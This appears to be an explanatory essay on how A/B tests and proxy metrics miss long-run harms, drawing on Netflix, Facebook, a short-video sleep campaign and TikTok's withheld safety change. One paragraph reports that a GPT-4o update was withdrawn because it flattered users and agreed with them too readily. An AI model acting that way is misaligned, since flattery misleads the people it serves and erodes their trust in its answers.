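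Zhang and colleagues report that, across 1,098 versions from 200 tests of personalisation, the two-week prediction and the two-month result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with the results 79% of the time. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. About 86.5% of the predictions were inconclusive, compared with 79% of the two-month results, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

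The two-week prediction picked out 65 of every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched after two months. It would also have led Netflix to launch about 17 others whose two-month results did not justify launching them, though none of those was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed improvements by running 53% more tests, which is easy when each test takes two weeks instead of nine.

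That is a good argument for short tests of ordinary changes at Netflix. But the two-month average includes the first two weeks, which guarantees some agreement between the two, and two months would have been too short to reveal the reversal at Facebook. The tests also covered only one kind of change, on a service with a curated catalogue and paying customers.

A surrogate works only if the change affects long-run behaviour only through the early behaviour that the company measures. Facebook's clickbait filter did not meet this condition. A model trained on data in which active users tend to stay active will predict a long-run loss from any change that lowers early activity. The filter lowered early activity, but evidently had some other effect that kept people coming back, perhaps greater trust in the feed.

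Companies can also learn the wrong weights. People with a lot of free time are active both this week and six months from now, so ordinary records make it look as if raising activity now raises it later. Researchers at Pandora compared several such estimates with the results of a 21-month experiment and found that many were biased and some had the wrong sign. Past experiments are a better source, but chance can still mislead. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, it will score higher after a week and again after two months, even if the change being tested did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, so that the same enthusiasts can't influence both.

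Netflix chose a new proxy metric by checking which launch rule would have worked best in 123 past tests. It had computed the metric for 257 tests by the time it published *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

Even a well-chosen surrogate can fail in an A/B test once teams start aiming at it, an example of Goodhart's law. One participant at the workshop described a company that notices a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it is no longer a good predictor of activity on day 60.

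### Harm that doesn't reduce use

In the cases above, users eventually used the worse product less, so a long enough test could find the problem. If people lose sleep because of an app or feel worse after using it, but open it just as often, even a two-year holdout will miss the harm unless the company measures something besides activity.

Chatbots have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that predicts the results of chatbot A/B tests before they run. Part of it estimates whether a user will return within six hours. In 113 comparisons from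 later tests, the tool never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. But Li and colleagues warn against treating such returns as a measure of welfare, since a person may come back because the answer was useful or because it wasn't. The same ambiguity misled Bing, where people searched again because the first search had failed. Li and colleagues recommend that the tool inform human review and never decide a launch by itself.

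An A/B test can include a survey that asks users how they are, but it is hard to measure satisfaction precisely enough to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 16/d² answers in each group.

| True effect on satisfaction, in standard deviations | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
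| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 16 million |

If one user in 50 answers a survey, getting 160,000 answers in each of two groups means sending it to 16 million people. Recording clicks takes no extra work, so the company will estimate a change's effect on engagement much more precisely than its effect on satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2020 Facebook document that describes the company's measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

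Small harms can add up without any test detecting them. A hundred launches that each lower satisfaction by 0.001 standard deviations lower it by 0.1 in total, roughly the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook for a month in 2018. No company could detect the harm from one of these launches with a survey, but detecting the total by comparing users who received all hundred with a holdout group that received none would take only 1,600 answers from each group. Surveying holdouts is therefore a much better use of limited survey answers than surveying every test.

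Narrow questions also make effects easier to detect. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly change general well-being. In 2020 Instagram compared its recent changes with a holdout group and found that people reported bullying about as often as before but described it as less severe, an improvement that a question about bullying in general would have missed.

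### Small groups

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If a change lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in 100 and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.003 standard deviations. A test would need about 1.8 million survey answers per group to detect that. If the company knew who the vulnerable users were and surveyed only them, about 180 answers per group would be enough.

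Identifying vulnerable users is difficult and may require health information that people would rather not give a social network. A company can instead look at what people see. YouTube researchers have described a change aimed at the 5% of users who watched the most "unhealthy" content, rather than at average viewing. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the effects of changes frequently differed widely between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while others found that most changes had similar proportional effects on everyone.

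A/B tests only include people who open the app during the test, so short tests overrepresent heavy users. They leave out anyone who quit in disgust the month before, even though winning those people back might be one of the better version's main benefits.

### Creators and other people outside the test

A test on a few viewers also leaves creators' incentives almost unchanged. Suppose a creator normally gets 100,000 views, and switching to angry headlines would reduce that by 10% under the old ranking but double it under a new one. While the company tests the new ranking on 1% of viewers, switching would give the creator 2,000 views from the test group and 89,100 from everyone else. That total of 91,100 is less than the creator would get without switching. Once the company launches the new ranking for everyone, the angry headlines would bring in 200,000 views.

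The company would therefore discover the new posts only after launch. A holdout can't reveal their effect either, because its users see posts by the same creators as everyone else. For example, the Facebook users who lost the clickbait filter still read posts from publishers who had to get past that filter to reach most of their audience. If Facebook had switched it off for everyone, publishers would have had more reason to write clickbait, and the long-run loss would probably have been larger.

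In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that such changes in what people post explain how ranking can do serious damage even when experiments find little or no effect on users' opinions. The argument is plausible, and it fits the cases of the creators who changed the length of their videos for YouTube and the publishers who complained to Meta. It doesn't establish how large the effect is. To measure that, a company could give different rankings to whole countries, or to groups of people who mostly read each other's posts, and then compare what they write. Such a test would need far more users than an ordinary one, because each country or group counts as only one observation.

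People who don't use the platform are even harder to include in an A/B test. If a test group sees more false rumours about a local shop, the shopkeeper's losses won't appear in any of the company's measures. Comparing the two groups' neighbourhoods wouldn't reveal the losses either, because users in both groups live on the same streets.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

An A/B test relies on the control group staying as it was, but a recommender learns from all its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which this learning seems to have worked against the platform's stated aim.

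The platform, one of the largest short-video apps in China, wanted to discourage people from watching late at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos of under thirty seconds telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking score of these videos for a random 10% of users:

score of a reminder = usual score + b

The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

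| Effect of being in the campaign group | Campaign week | Next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Only 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

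Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm's estimates of some users' interest in celebrities were too low. Because it rarely showed these users celebrity videos, it collected little data that could correct the estimates. The campaign made it show them a celebrity video about going to bed. Some users watched, and their views became training data for a system that rewards staying up, so the algorithm kept recommending similar videos after the bonus had ended.

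The changes in people's feeds partly support this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, categories that had often appeared with celebrity videos gained a larger share of recommendations, while news and books lost some. Live streams are a useful check because the campaign's bonus didn't affect them. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, time spent watching live streams should have risen too.

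But the researchers infer the retraining from the feeds, and other findings fit that explanation less well. The share of games rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%, which is odd if the algorithm had mainly learned that people like celebrities. People who stay up late may simply watch more games, so the extra viewing may have partly caused the change in the feeds. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effect on recommendations among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates show that pattern, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. A near-doubling of late-night use after one short video is also surprising enough that the experiment should be repeated.

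An ordinary A/B test would have caught part of this. Late-night use rose during the campaign week, so a team that had chosen late-night use as its success metric would have seen the campaign fail. A one-week test would have missed the weeks of extra use that followed. A team that measured how many people watched the reminders, or how long people spent on the app, would have called the campaign a success.

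The test may also have understated the effect. Both groups used the same recommender, so what it learned from the campaign group could have changed the control group's feeds too, which would shrink the measured difference. The same problem can hide part of a harm or a benefit in any test of a system that learns from its users. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether people slept less or enjoyed the extra videos, so it is unknown whether the extra viewing harmed them.

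### TikTok's withheld safety change

Every holdout keeps a change from some users, which is harder to defend when the change is a safety measure. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from repeatedly showing people videos on harmful subjects. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, summarises a Bloomberg report on a confidential company document about the rollout. TikTok kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how much people keep using the app.

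One of those users was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It judged that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and that almost 10% did break them. This does not establish that the test caused his death, or that the new version would have prevented it. But the review illustrates why a platform might want such a change, since moderators who judge videos one at a time will leave up a long run of permitted videos on the same dark subject.

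Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to TikTok in August 2026 to ask why it had included minors in the control group. The company had told Bloomberg that it continued to invest significantly in safety, including systems that detect and remove content that breaks its rules. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then added the test to an existing lawsuit, claiming that TikTok had made the experience of these users "less safe by design". According to Carville and Mekelburg (2026) in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, TikTok confirmed in court that some users may keep the original version during its tests, but denied that the tests make the platform less safe for them. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features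 to understand how they work in the real world. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

TikTok's defence has some merit. Safety changes can fail or backfire, as the sleep reminders did, and a company that launches them for everyone at once may never find out that they did. Facebook's two-year comparison also withheld protections from some users, and it produced some of the best public evidence that filtering clickbait keeps people coming back.

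The case against TikTok's test rests on its purpose and its size. TikTok was reportedly checking whether the safety change reduced use, not whether it made people safer. By the rule of thumb above, 160,000 users on each side would be enough to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations on a measure like stickiness, but TikTok withheld the change from 15 million, almost a hundred times as many. A group that large would be easier to justify if the company had been looking for a reduction in rare and serious harms, which requires very large samples. Medical researchers who withhold a promising treatment usually need the participants' consent, take extra care with children, and agree in advance to stop the trial if the treatment clearly works. A platform could similarly leave minors out of safety holdouts and end the comparison as soon as the evidence favours the safer version.
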